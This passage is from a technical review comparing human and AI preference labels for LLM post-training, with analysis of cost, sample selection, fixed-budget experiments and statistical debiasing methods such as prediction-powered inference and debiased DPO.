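Another test gives a better idea of what people added. Liu and colleagues had the gold pairs labelled again by several methods and measured agreement with the original labels:

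| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who had used AI tools, and the examples came from the same gold set, so the test favours the guided methods. That bias doesn't explain why people without AI tools beat AI alone by 13 points on subjective pairs. On these pairs, the human annotators seem to have shared preferences that the AI labels didn't reflect.

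Yet the project spent most of its human effort on pairs with an objectively better answer and little controversy, and annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may also leave out minority preferences. Their results are better evidence for careful checking than for the value of human taste.

### Finding the AI labeller's mistakes

Skywork used its reward model's errors to decide which pairs AI should label next. RLTHF, a method Xu and colleagues developed at Microsoft in 2025, uses a reward model to select pairs for people to label.

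GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then take the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose and subtract its score for the answer GPT-4o rejected. If GPT-4o usually chooses the more accurate summary but picks the less accurate one in a particular pair, the reward model will tend to score the rejected summary higher, making the difference negative, because it has learned the general pattern.

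Sorting the pairs from the largest gap to the most negative gives a falling curve with two sharp bends. Labels before the first bend, called the elbow, are mostly right, while those after the second, called the knee, are often wrong. Suppose the gap is 3 at the elbow and 0.5 at the knee. The method keeps labels with gaps above 3 and automatically reverses those with gaps below −3, since the reward model's scores contradict them as strongly as they support the labels it keeps. People start labelling at −3, where the AI label is probably wrong but the scores give weaker evidence of it.

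The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels. To give the human labels more influence, they repeat each human label four times in the training data and leave out many of the AI labels closest to the knee. The cycle then starts again with the new reward model. In each round, people label 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The last reward model labels the full dataset, and the researchers train the policy on those labels with DPO.

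Xu and colleagues tested the method on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and 93,000 pairs of OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They used human labels for about 9,700 of the dialogue pairs (6%) and about 6,500 of the summary pairs (7%). The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the AI judge, preferred each policy's answers to the SFT model's.

| Labels used to train the policy | Dialogue | Summaries |
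|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did at least as well as full human annotation on both tasks. With 4,000 test prompts, a difference of about 2 points could be due to chance, so its lead over the corrected human labels is small enough to treat as a tie.

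### Where RLTHF's human labels came from

The RLTHF experiment took its human labels from the existing dataset instead of collecting new ones. Beforehand, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary ones. They used these corrected labels as the human judgements throughout.

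RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern. The original annotators' mistakes don't fit it either, so without the corrections the method would have kept selecting examples whose human labels were wrong. Policies trained on the corrected labels were also better than those trained on the originals.

But the correction makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers needed every human label to make the correction, whereas a company using RLTHF would have only 6 or 7% of them. The correction also produces labels that a reward model can predict. With 6% human labelling, RLTHF's reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on dialogue, while the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on Anthropic's original human labels reached 72% to 76%. A real annotator would see the hardest pairs in the dataset and would probably make more mistakes on them than on average. The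 6–7% figure applies to an unusually consistent annotator, and the saving could be smaller with real ones.

GPT-4o's uncorrected labels covered the same pairs as the original human labels. The policies trained on the two sets differed by 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries, both within the margin of error. This is consistent with the tie that Lee and colleagues found in 2023.

It's also unclear how much RLTHF gained from choosing the right pairs. In an ablation with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, the full method's reward model reached 87.7% accuracy on dialogue after five rounds, compared with 75.7% without any human labels. With human labels on chosen pairs, but without repeating those labels or removing doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%. Correcting the labels most likely to be wrong made almost no difference until the training data gave those corrections more weight.

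Xu and colleagues describe the random arm as GPT-4o's labels with human labels added, and don't mention either adjustment. If that arm used neither, RLTHF's lead over it combines the benefits of targeting and of the adjustments. A run with randomly chosen human labels and both adjustments would separate the two effects.

A few human labels can also be effective without any targeting. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, the probe that labelled Anthropic's dialogue pairs used about 500 of the original labels. The IPO policy trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of the human comparisons against a policy trained on 50,000 original labels. A likely reason is that the probe applied one consistent standard, while the original labels contained many contradictions. RLTHF may also have benefited from consistency, since a single reward model produced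 all its final labels.

### Chosen pairs against random pairs

Researchers have long hoped to use fewer labels by labeling only the most informative pairs, an approach called active learning. Studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether it works better than choosing pairs at random.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful gain from choosing which pairs to label instead of picking them at random. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and a labeller marks some of them. Their selection method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then took the pairs from those prompts with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. With the same number of labels, policies trained on random pairs won about as often as policies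 trained on chosen ones, and sometimes more often. Selection also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

Selecting pairs did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When it was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and used only AI labels.

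*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, also with an AI labeller. Thirty models answered each prompt, and a group of small networks predicted the quality of each answer and how uncertain that prediction was. One of the paper's methods, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers whose quality could plausibly differ most. Suppose answer A has a predicted score of 2.0, give or take 0.5, B has 0.5, give or take 0.2, and C has 1.0, give or take 1.5. A and B have the largest predicted gap, 1.5, but it could plausibly reach only 2.2. The gap between A and C could reach 3.0, because A could be as high as 2.5 and C as low as −0.5, so DeltaUCB sends A and C to the labeller. With as little as a sixth of the labels, datasets built by such methods matched or beat ones built by fixed rules.

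The source of the answers may explain the disagreement. In online DPO, all the answers come from one policy, so a random pair is probably about as useful as any other. When the answers come from 30 models of very different ability, many random pairs are of little use, so there is more to gain from choosing the pairs.

A developer cannot learn from either study where people are needed. Melikidze and colleagues select pairs with a clear difference in quality. Almost any competent labeller can probably mark these, and a pair can be very useful for training without needing a person to label it. RLTHF sends people to pairs where the AI label is probably wrong, which are often close calls.

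Two other studies report gains from choosing which pairs to label. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study this choice when answers are cheap to generate but human labels are expensive. Ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs, and a developer can pick the best few across all prompts before sending a single batch to annotators. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best possible one. In both bounds, the choice of pairs matters only through a matrix that measures how much the labels reveal about the parameters that affect the policy. On film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, their selection rule made better use of a fixed number of labels than common alternatives did. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over earlier selection methods, both in reward-model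 accuracy and in picking the best of several answers.

The theory in Han and colleagues' paper assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that an annotator's errors depend only on the gap in reward. Labels from several annotators with different tastes or habits will not fit that assumption well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives reason to worry about this, although it studied simulated control tasks, not language models. Its main experiments used artificial labels that always favoured the behaviour with the higher reward, and on most tasks its selection method matched or beat the alternatives. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods learned the preferences well or did better with chosen pairs than with random ones.

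## The same number of labels or the same money

Studies of how to choose pairs for labelling usually compare methods at the same number of labels. But AI labels are so much cheaper than human ones that a different method can perform best when budgets are equal.

Lee and colleagues used the same number of labels in the human and AI arms. They estimated that a human label cost $0.67 in 2023 and an AI label $0.06. At those prices, labeling their 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model. Raters liked the two policies about equally, so a developer who chose AI labels would have saved about $56,000. Spending that money on about 900,000 more AI labels might have produced a better policy than the human labels did, but only if adding labels was still improving the policy.

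Let $h(n)$ be the win rate after training on $n$ human pairs and $s(n)$ the win rate after training on $n$ synthetic ones, and let $c_h$ and $c_s$ be the prices per pair. An equal-count study compares $h(n)$ with $s(n)$. An equal-money study with budget $B$ compares

$$h\!\left(\frac{B}{c_h}\right)\quad\text{with}\quad s\!\left(\frac{B}{c_s}\right)$$

If $s$ stops rising after a few thousand pairs, spending more on the cheap source doesn't help, and the expensive source can catch up as the budget grows. A test at a single budget wouldn't show this.

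### One budget, two kinds of data

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at several budgets. They trained three pretrained models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on helpfulness and summarisation. For each model, they applied SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the pairs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and ran each configuration with two random seeds.

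The human helpfulness pairs came from the general part of HelpSteer3 and from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and the human summary pairs came from OpenAI's Reddit collection. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated the synthetic pairs, and Qwen-3-32B labeled them. The AI judge scored each policy's answers to 2,048 test prompts against the human-preferred reference answers.

The researchers priced a human pair at $1.30, a synthetic helpfulness pair at $0.0102 and a synthetic summary pair at $0.0194. Labelling made up almost all of the synthetic cost. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while collecting 32 votes on each pair cost $1,052.67. With one vote per pair, a helpfulness pair would cost about $0.0005. Single votes matched the majority 92% of the time, so about 8% of the labels would change.

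| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human sets are tiny at the shared budgets. With batches of 16 and two passes through the data, the 76 human pairs that $100 bought provided about 10 steps of SFT and 10 of DPO. The synthetic helpfulness pairs bought for the same amount provided more than 1,200 steps of each. Banerjee and colleagues consider the small human sets too small to train on meaningfully, and added the $13,000 tier to see whether human data would eventually match synthetic data.

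### Synthetic data led early, then levelled off

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on both tasks. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. When the budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest that the models learned little from extra pairs because all the pairs came from one generator and one labeller.

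Models trained on HelpSteer3 barely improved on the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of HelpSteer3 data, Llama and Qwen beat their best helpfulness scores with synthetic data, but Olmo didn't. On summaries, no model trained on human data matched its best score with synthetic data. Llama, for example, peaked at 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

The same experiment also allows a rough comparison at equal numbers of pairs, because the $13,000 human tier has 10,000 pairs and the $100 synthetic tier for helpfulness has about 9,800. On helpfulness, Llama and Qwen did better with the 10,000 human pairs than with any amount of synthetic data tested, including the 9,800 pairs, but they did better with synthetic data when the money was equal.

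For summaries, synthetic data is probably better at both the same number of labels and the same budget. About 10,300 synthetic pairs cost $200, and half that budget was enough for most of the improvement. The advantage of synthetic summaries therefore can't come only from buying more of them.

Qwen could already summarise before any of this training, winning 41% of its comparisons, while the other two models started near zero. Small amounts of human data made it worse:

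| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

A developer who stopped at $1,000 would have concluded that human labels harm the model, and would have needed to spend nearly eight times as much to get back to the starting point. Banerjee and colleagues think a small training set damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The damage may come from imitating old Reddit summaries during SFT rather than from the preference labels. Running DPO without that SFT stage would help separate the two possible causes.

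The last 2,000 pairs cost $2,600 and raised the win rate by one point, which is within the margin of error for 2,048 prompts. The win rate from human data may be levelling off here too, below what synthetic data reached for a few hundred dollars.

### Mixtures at $13,000

The researchers also divided a $13,000 budget between the two sources and pooled the pairs. They spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data, because spending more on synthetic data would have made the set overwhelmingly synthetic. The table gives the number of pairs from each source for four of these splits.

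| Human/synthetic share of money | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic per human pair, helpfulness | Synthetic per human pair, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 63,700 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 96/4 | 9,600 | 51,000 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 98/2 | 9,800 | 25,500 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 12,700 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

No mixture had a higher average win rate than the better of the two pure sources, and several did worse than both. With Llama on summaries, every mixture scored between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for synthetic data alone. The closest to an exception was Qwen on helpfulness. At two of the splits, the better of the two seeds slightly beat the best human result, but the average of the two seeds did not.

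Banerjee and colleagues advise practitioners to commit to either human or AI labels. That advice is sound for a developer who would otherwise mix the two in the proportions studied, but the experiments cover only a narrow range. Every mixture contained at least 9,500 human pairs, and people supplied between 13% and 44% of the helpfulness pairs. The hybrids that worked well used a much smaller share of human labels, 6–7% in RLTHF and under 2% in Skywork.

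Testing such ratios on helpfulness would not require a large budget. A developer could spend $500 on each source and get 384 human pairs and about 49,000 synthetic ones, a ratio of 128 to one. But splitting $13,000 evenly between the sources would require 637,000 synthetic pairs, six times as many as the researchers generated.

The sweep also tested only one way of combining the data, simple pooling. It did not test training on synthetic pairs first and human pairs afterwards, giving human pairs more weight, or having people correct the labels on synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small amount of targeted human data might be a cheaper way to raise the limit on performance with synthetic data. The reasons simple pooling often fails don't necessarily apply to these other methods.

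### Why the Reddit preferences failed

SHP did much worse than HelpSteer3. Its win rates levelled off or fell as the budget grew, and dropped below the untrained baseline for all three models. SHP's labels come from Reddit scores, and readers also upvote views their community shares, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more helpful answer.

The researchers tried to clean SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, including AskEngineers and AskBaking, taking one pair per post, and requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score. It still did badly, and they concluded that the problem was probably the preferences, not the topics.

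Another explanation fits equally well. The answers are forum comments, so SFT taught the models to write like forum users, while the judge compared their output with an assistant's answers. None of the filters changed that. Lee and colleagues got no clear improvement from SHP with AI labels either, although AI labels should have helped if the Reddit votes were the only problem.

Either way, the result is weak evidence about paid annotators, since nobody hired any to make SHP. SHP is also free to download, so the $1.30 charged for each pair is an estimate of what similar data might cost to commission, as it is for HelpSteer3 and the Reddit summaries.

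Banerjee and colleagues also report that Anthropic's dialogue data performed between SHP and HelpSteer3. But in an appendix they say they used that dataset only for evaluation and as a template for the synthetic conversations, not for training. Until they resolve the contradiction, that result is not usable evidence.

### What else differed between the arms

Some of the differences in prompts and answers favour the synthetic arm. The researchers gave the generator an example from Anthropic's dialogue data as a guide to format and length, filtered its conversations to match that dataset's lengths, and tested every policy on prompts from the same dataset. Examples in both that dataset and the filtered synthetic data average 180 tokens, while HelpSteer3's average 1,052.

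On summaries, the prompts for the AI labeller and the AI judge both asked about coverage, accuracy and coherence, in much the same words, and told the model to give less weight to polished prose. The people who labelled OpenAI's summaries years earlier did not work from these prompts. Training on synthetic data therefore used a standard close to the one in the test, which may be part of why human data never matched its results. Length bias in the judge is a less likely explanation, because policies trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers on average than those trained on human data.

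The synthetic arm also benefits from earlier training that its price doesn't include. The Tülu 3 generator had already been through SFT, and Qwen-3-32B had been through full post-training. A pretrained model that imitates the generator's answers gets some of the value of that training for a cent per pair. This saves a developer money, but it isn't evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

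Other limits could shift the result in either direction. An 8-billion-parameter generator is weak by current standards, and a stronger one might raise the ceiling for synthetic data or reach the same ceiling at a different cost. Larger policies, or policies trained without LoRA, might also respond differently. The budgets cover only data, not training, and training on 98,000 pairs takes more than 100 times as many steps as training on 769.

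### Where the $1.30 comes from

The human price is an estimate based on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations in which they tried to make an assistant behave badly, or $1.54 per conversation. Dividing by the roughly 45,000 entries in the public version of the data gives about $1.33, which Banerjee and colleagues rounded to $1.30.

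The workers chose between two answers at every turn, so one conversation could produce several preference pairs. Most conversations had one to four turns, and with four, each comparison might have cost as little as $0.39. But the workers also had to think of attacks and write messages, which annotators judging ready-made pairs don't do. Ganguli and colleagues report that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. Banerjee and colleagues leave out engineering costs for both sources.

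They tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions held throughout. That range is narrow compared with the differences between published estimates:

| Labels | Human price per pair | AI price per pair | Human price as a multiple of AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-4, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Chinese assistant, GPT-3.5, 2024 | ¥6.30 | about ¥0.009 | about 700 |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.67 | $0.0011 | about 600 |
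| Helpfulness, Qwen-3-32B, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Summaries, Qwen-3-32B, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

Lee and colleagues calculated the first row from price lists. Their AI label took two passes, each with 830 tokens of input at $0.03 per thousand and 61 tokens of output at $0.06 per thousand. For the human label, they multiplied the 304 words an annotator would read by Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. They left out the costs of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller.

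The second row comes from *HRLAIF* (2024). Its human price covers three annotators per pair, while AI labels cost ¥0.32 for nine answers to a prompt, which form 36 pairs. The third row comes from *Balancing the Budget* (2025), an earlier fixed-budget study that compared SFT data with preference data and took its human price from Lee and colleagues. The prices in the last two rows include writing the prompts and answers and collecting 32 votes per label.

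A GPT-4o label in 2025 cost about a fiftieth of Lee and colleagues' GPT-4 estimate, but AI labels can still be expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs about $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, assuming 10,000 tokens for each. Three crowdworker labels cost £0.41 per example. The task was to label sentiment rather than compare answers, but the cost of comparisons can be calculated the same way. Collecting 32 votes at $0.36 each would cost $11.52 per pair, almost nine times the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues allow for a person.

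### What experts cost

The price of human labels also depends on who provides them. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. Published rates for experts can be well above his range for human labels.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared AI-written legal work and took a median of 1.92 minutes per pair. The researchers valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, or $4 per pair. Lawyers at large firms worked for free, but the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour, or $32 per pair. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in different pairings, so a completely new pair would probably take longer.

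Comparing longer answers can take much more time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators earned about €15 an hour and were expected to judge six pairs of code an hour with written reasons, which comes to about €2.50 per pair.

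Hourly rates vary as widely as the time per pair. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for AI training work, with a typical range of $35 to $150. For law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* listed rates from $24 on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported advertisements offering attorneys $400. These are workers' rates, so a developer would also have to pay the vendor's margin. The jobs may involve writing or grading instead of choosing between two answers.

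### The break-even at an expert price

For Llama and Qwen, human helpfulness data overtook the best synthetic result somewhere between 769 and 10,000 pairs. At $1.30 a pair, the break-even point is between $1,000 and $13,000. The table shows the break-even point at higher prices, assuming each expert pair is as useful for training as a HelpSteer3 pair.

| Who labels, and how long a pair takes | Price per pair | Pairs for $1,000 | Break-even range |
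|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed crowdworker price | $1.30 | 769 | $1,000 to $13,000 |
| Lawyer at $125 an hour, 1.92 minutes | $4.00 | 250 | $3,100 to $40,000 |
| Median AI trainer at $50 an hour, 7 minutes | $5.82 | 171 | $4,500 to $58,000 |
| Attorney at $400 an hour, 1.92 minutes | $12.80 | 78 | $9,800 to $128,000 |
| Attorney at $400 an hour, 7 minutes | $46.56 | 21 | $36,000 to $466,000 |

These prices are for one person's judgement. NVIDIA collected at least three for every HelpSteer3 pair, so repeating its procedure with $4 judgements would cost at least $12 per pair, or $120,000 for 10,000 pairs. At $1.30 per judgement, the same 10,000 pairs would cost at least $39,000 instead of $13,000.

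Experts could still be worth the money if each of their pairs improved the model more. To match the $1.30 break-even, a $4 pair would have to improve the model as much as about three HelpSteer3 pairs, and a $46.56 pair as much as about 36. That seems unlikely for everyday questions, which most people can judge. It is more plausible in law or medicine, where a non-expert may not notice the error that makes one answer worse. However, nobody has plotted human and synthetic data against cost in those fields.

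Yang and colleagues tested how well lawyers and AI models recognise quality in legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents meant to be excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the document meant to be better 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 69% of the time between excellent and good documents, and 67% between good and intermediate ones. By that measure, the lawyers' labels were no more accurate than GPT-5.4's.

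But lawyers and GPT-5.4 often ranked the three levels differently on individual tasks, with an average correlation of only 0.375. Some of that disagreement is noise, because each ranking has only three places. The rest could reflect professional judgement that GPT-5.4 lacks. To find out whether that judgement is worth $4 a pair, a developer would have to train policies on both sets of labels.

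## Why adding human labels to AI labels often fails, and how to correct it

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them, but Lee and colleagues saw no benefit when they tried this on summaries. They trained a reward model on OpenAI's human labels together with labels from PaLM 2 Large. Raters preferred the resulting policy to SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Correcting for length lowers the figures to 61% and 67%. In direct comparisons, the pooled policy beat the human-only policy 48% of the time, or 46% after the correction.

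Pooling the labels may have failed to help here because the policy had already learned most of what it could from OpenAI's 92,000 human labels, so more labels of either kind would have added little. This is more likely than harm from the AI labels, because a policy trained only on AI labels had tied with one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest either training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the new policy's answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones. The extra AI labels would be cheap, but they would make pooling work worse if the labeller has a consistent bias.

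### Why the error doesn't average out

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers in 50% of pairs, and an AI labeller chooses it in 60%. A random set of 1,000 human labels will usually give an estimate within about 3 points of 50%. Adding 99,000 AI labels moves the pooled estimate to about 59.9%, and adding 999,000 moves it to 59.99%. A consistent error doesn't average out, so pooling $n$ human labels with $N$ AI labels leaves a share

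$$\frac{N}{n+N}$$

of the AI labeller's bias, which is 99% in the first mixture.

The same arithmetic applies to training, because each update to the model's weights is based on a gradient averaged over pairs. In the helpfulness mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues pooled at a fixed budget, more than half of the pairs were synthetic, so most of any bias in the synthetic labels would have remained.

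At the start of DPO, when the policy is still identical to the reference model, random labelling errors shrink the average gradient but, unlike a consistent bias towards long answers, don't change its direction. Flipping a share $q$ of the labels at random multiplies the average gradient by $1-2q$. If an AI labeller's labels match people's preferences except for random mistakes one time in five, the gradient is 60% as long as it would be without the mistakes.

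In experiments on mixing human and AI labels, researchers often simulate the AI labeller by flipping some of a dataset's labels at random. This tests how well a method copes with noise but reveals little about how it copes with bias.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to measure the AI labeller's error. Suppose the AI labeller picks the longer answer in 60% of 99,000 pairs. People and the AI both label another 1,000 pairs, and the AI picks the longer answer in 61.5% of them and people in 51%. The AI's figure is 10.5 points too high on these pairs, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 49.5%. As a formula, the estimate is

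$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat z_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i-\hat z_i\big)$$

where $z$ is a human label and $\hat z$ an AI label, each 1 if the labeller chose the longer answer and 0 otherwise.

The AI labels are biased but still useful here. They show that the long answers in the 1,000 shared pairs were slightly more appealing than those in the large set, and the correction accounts for this difference.

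The estimate is right on average, however poor the AI labels are, provided the shared pairs are a random sample. A developer therefore can't simply use targeted human labels. If the AI labeller errs on 20% of all pairs but on 50% of those chosen for checking, subtracting the larger error would overcorrect. The estimate is also right only relative to the human labels, so it keeps any bias the annotators share.

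Even an estimate that is right on average can be too noisy to use. The table gives the variance of the corrected estimate relative to the variance from human labels alone, which is set to 1. The calculation assumes that the supply of AI labels is unlimited and that people and the AI each choose the first response in about half the pairs.

| AI agreement with people | Variance, full correction | Variance, best-tuned correction | Equivalent number of human labels, per label collected |
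|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 68% | 1.28 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 78% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2.78 |

Full correction reduces the noise only if the AI agrees with people more than 75% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash matched Arena users' votes 68% of the time, so fully correcting its labels would give a less certain estimate than using the votes alone.

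The tuned version multiplies the AI labels' contribution by a number between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which applies the full correction. With the best multiplier, the variance is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and AI labels. This is never worse than human labels alone. But the developer has to estimate the multiplier from the same scarce human labels, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what that costs. For normally distributed data, the tuned correction beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds

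$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.03 for 1,000. If the developer avoids using the same labels for both jobs by splitting them in half and swapping the halves, the threshold for 20 labels rises to 0.35.

Mani and colleagues study estimating averages, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to methods that reduce the noise in a gradient. An AI labeller with 68% agreement has a correlation of 0.36 with people, which is above all these thresholds. With a few hundred human labels or more, a tuned correction is therefore unlikely to do much harm. The larger problem is that, at 68% agreement, it helps only as much as having 15% more human labels.

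### Debiased DPO

In February 2026, Xia and colleagues applied this correction to the DPO loss. Let $\ell(\pi;z)$ be the policy's loss on a pair with the human label and $\ell(\pi;\hat z)$ its loss with the AI label. The debiased loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}}\ell(\pi;\hat z)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}w\,\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z)-\ell(\pi;z)\big]$$

where $w$ is a weight, explained below, that equals 1 when both sets of answers come from the same model.

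Suppose the policy's average loss on the AI-labelled set is 0.60. On the pairs that humans also labelled, its loss is 0.58 with the AI's labels and 0.66 with the human ones. The loss is 0.08 lower with the AI's labels because the policy has partly learned the AI labeller's habits. Adding 0.08 to the original 0.60 gives a corrected loss of 0.68, which further training has to reduce.

Only disagreements affect the correction, because the bracket is zero when the two labels match. In the earlier pair about South Africa's president, the policy favoured the Ramaphosa answer by 0.8. If the person chose that answer and the AI chose the other, the losses are 0.37 and 1.17, and the bracket is 0.80, equal to the policy's gap. This holds for every disagreement, so the correction rewards the policy for widening the gap in favour of the human choice.

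In ordinary DPO, widening the gap between two answers lowers the loss by less and less as the gap grows. With the debiased loss, this benefit doesn't level off for disputed pairs, so a policy flexible enough to memorise them could in principle keep lowering the loss by pushing their answers further apart. Xia and colleagues' guarantees exclude this case by assuming that rewards are bounded. A developer might need to limit the gaps or stop training early.

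The weight $w$ adjusts for human-labelled answers that come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Each answer's ratio is the probability that the AI set's model would write it divided by the probability that the human set's model would, and $w$ is the product of the ratios for the two answers in a pair. If the first answer is twice as likely under the AI set's model and the second is 1.5 times as likely, the pair counts three times. These weights can become extreme for long text. If each of an answer's 100 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the whole answer is about 131 times as likely, so a handful of pairs could dominate the correction.

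Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the debiased policy falls short of the best one. One term shrinks as the number of AI labels grows, and another is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is how often the AI and people disagree. They interpret this as AI labels increasing the effective number of human labels. That is true when disagreement is rare, but the bound omits constant factors. In the estimation example, full correction loses its advantage once disagreement reaches 25%.

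### How debiased DPO performed

For their main tests, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by flipping a random 40% of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. They then restored the true label on a random 20% of the pairs, which left about a third of all the labels wrong. The pooled policy trained on all of these labels, treating them the same. Another policy trained on the original labels for every pair. The models were small, with 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks.

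In another test, the AI labels came from a real but weak labeller, Qwen3-1.7B, and labels from the much larger Qwen3-30B were used in place of human labels. The two models' labels matched on 62% of pairs.

| Task | Source of "human" labels | SFT | Pooled | Debiased | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o mini | none | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
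| Anthropic dialogue | People | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Anthropic dialogue, weak labeller | Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The review figures are win rates against SFT, scored by a sentiment classifier. The first summary and dialogue rows show how often GPT-4o mini preferred the policy's answer, sampled with low randomness, to a reference answer.

Debiasing beat pooling by 7 to 14 points. With randomly flipped labels, it came within 3 points of training on all the true labels. At higher randomness, it slightly outperformed training on all the true labels on summaries, at 63.9% against 62.1%. All the labels in each test covered the same kind of answers, so none of the tests really tested the reweighting.

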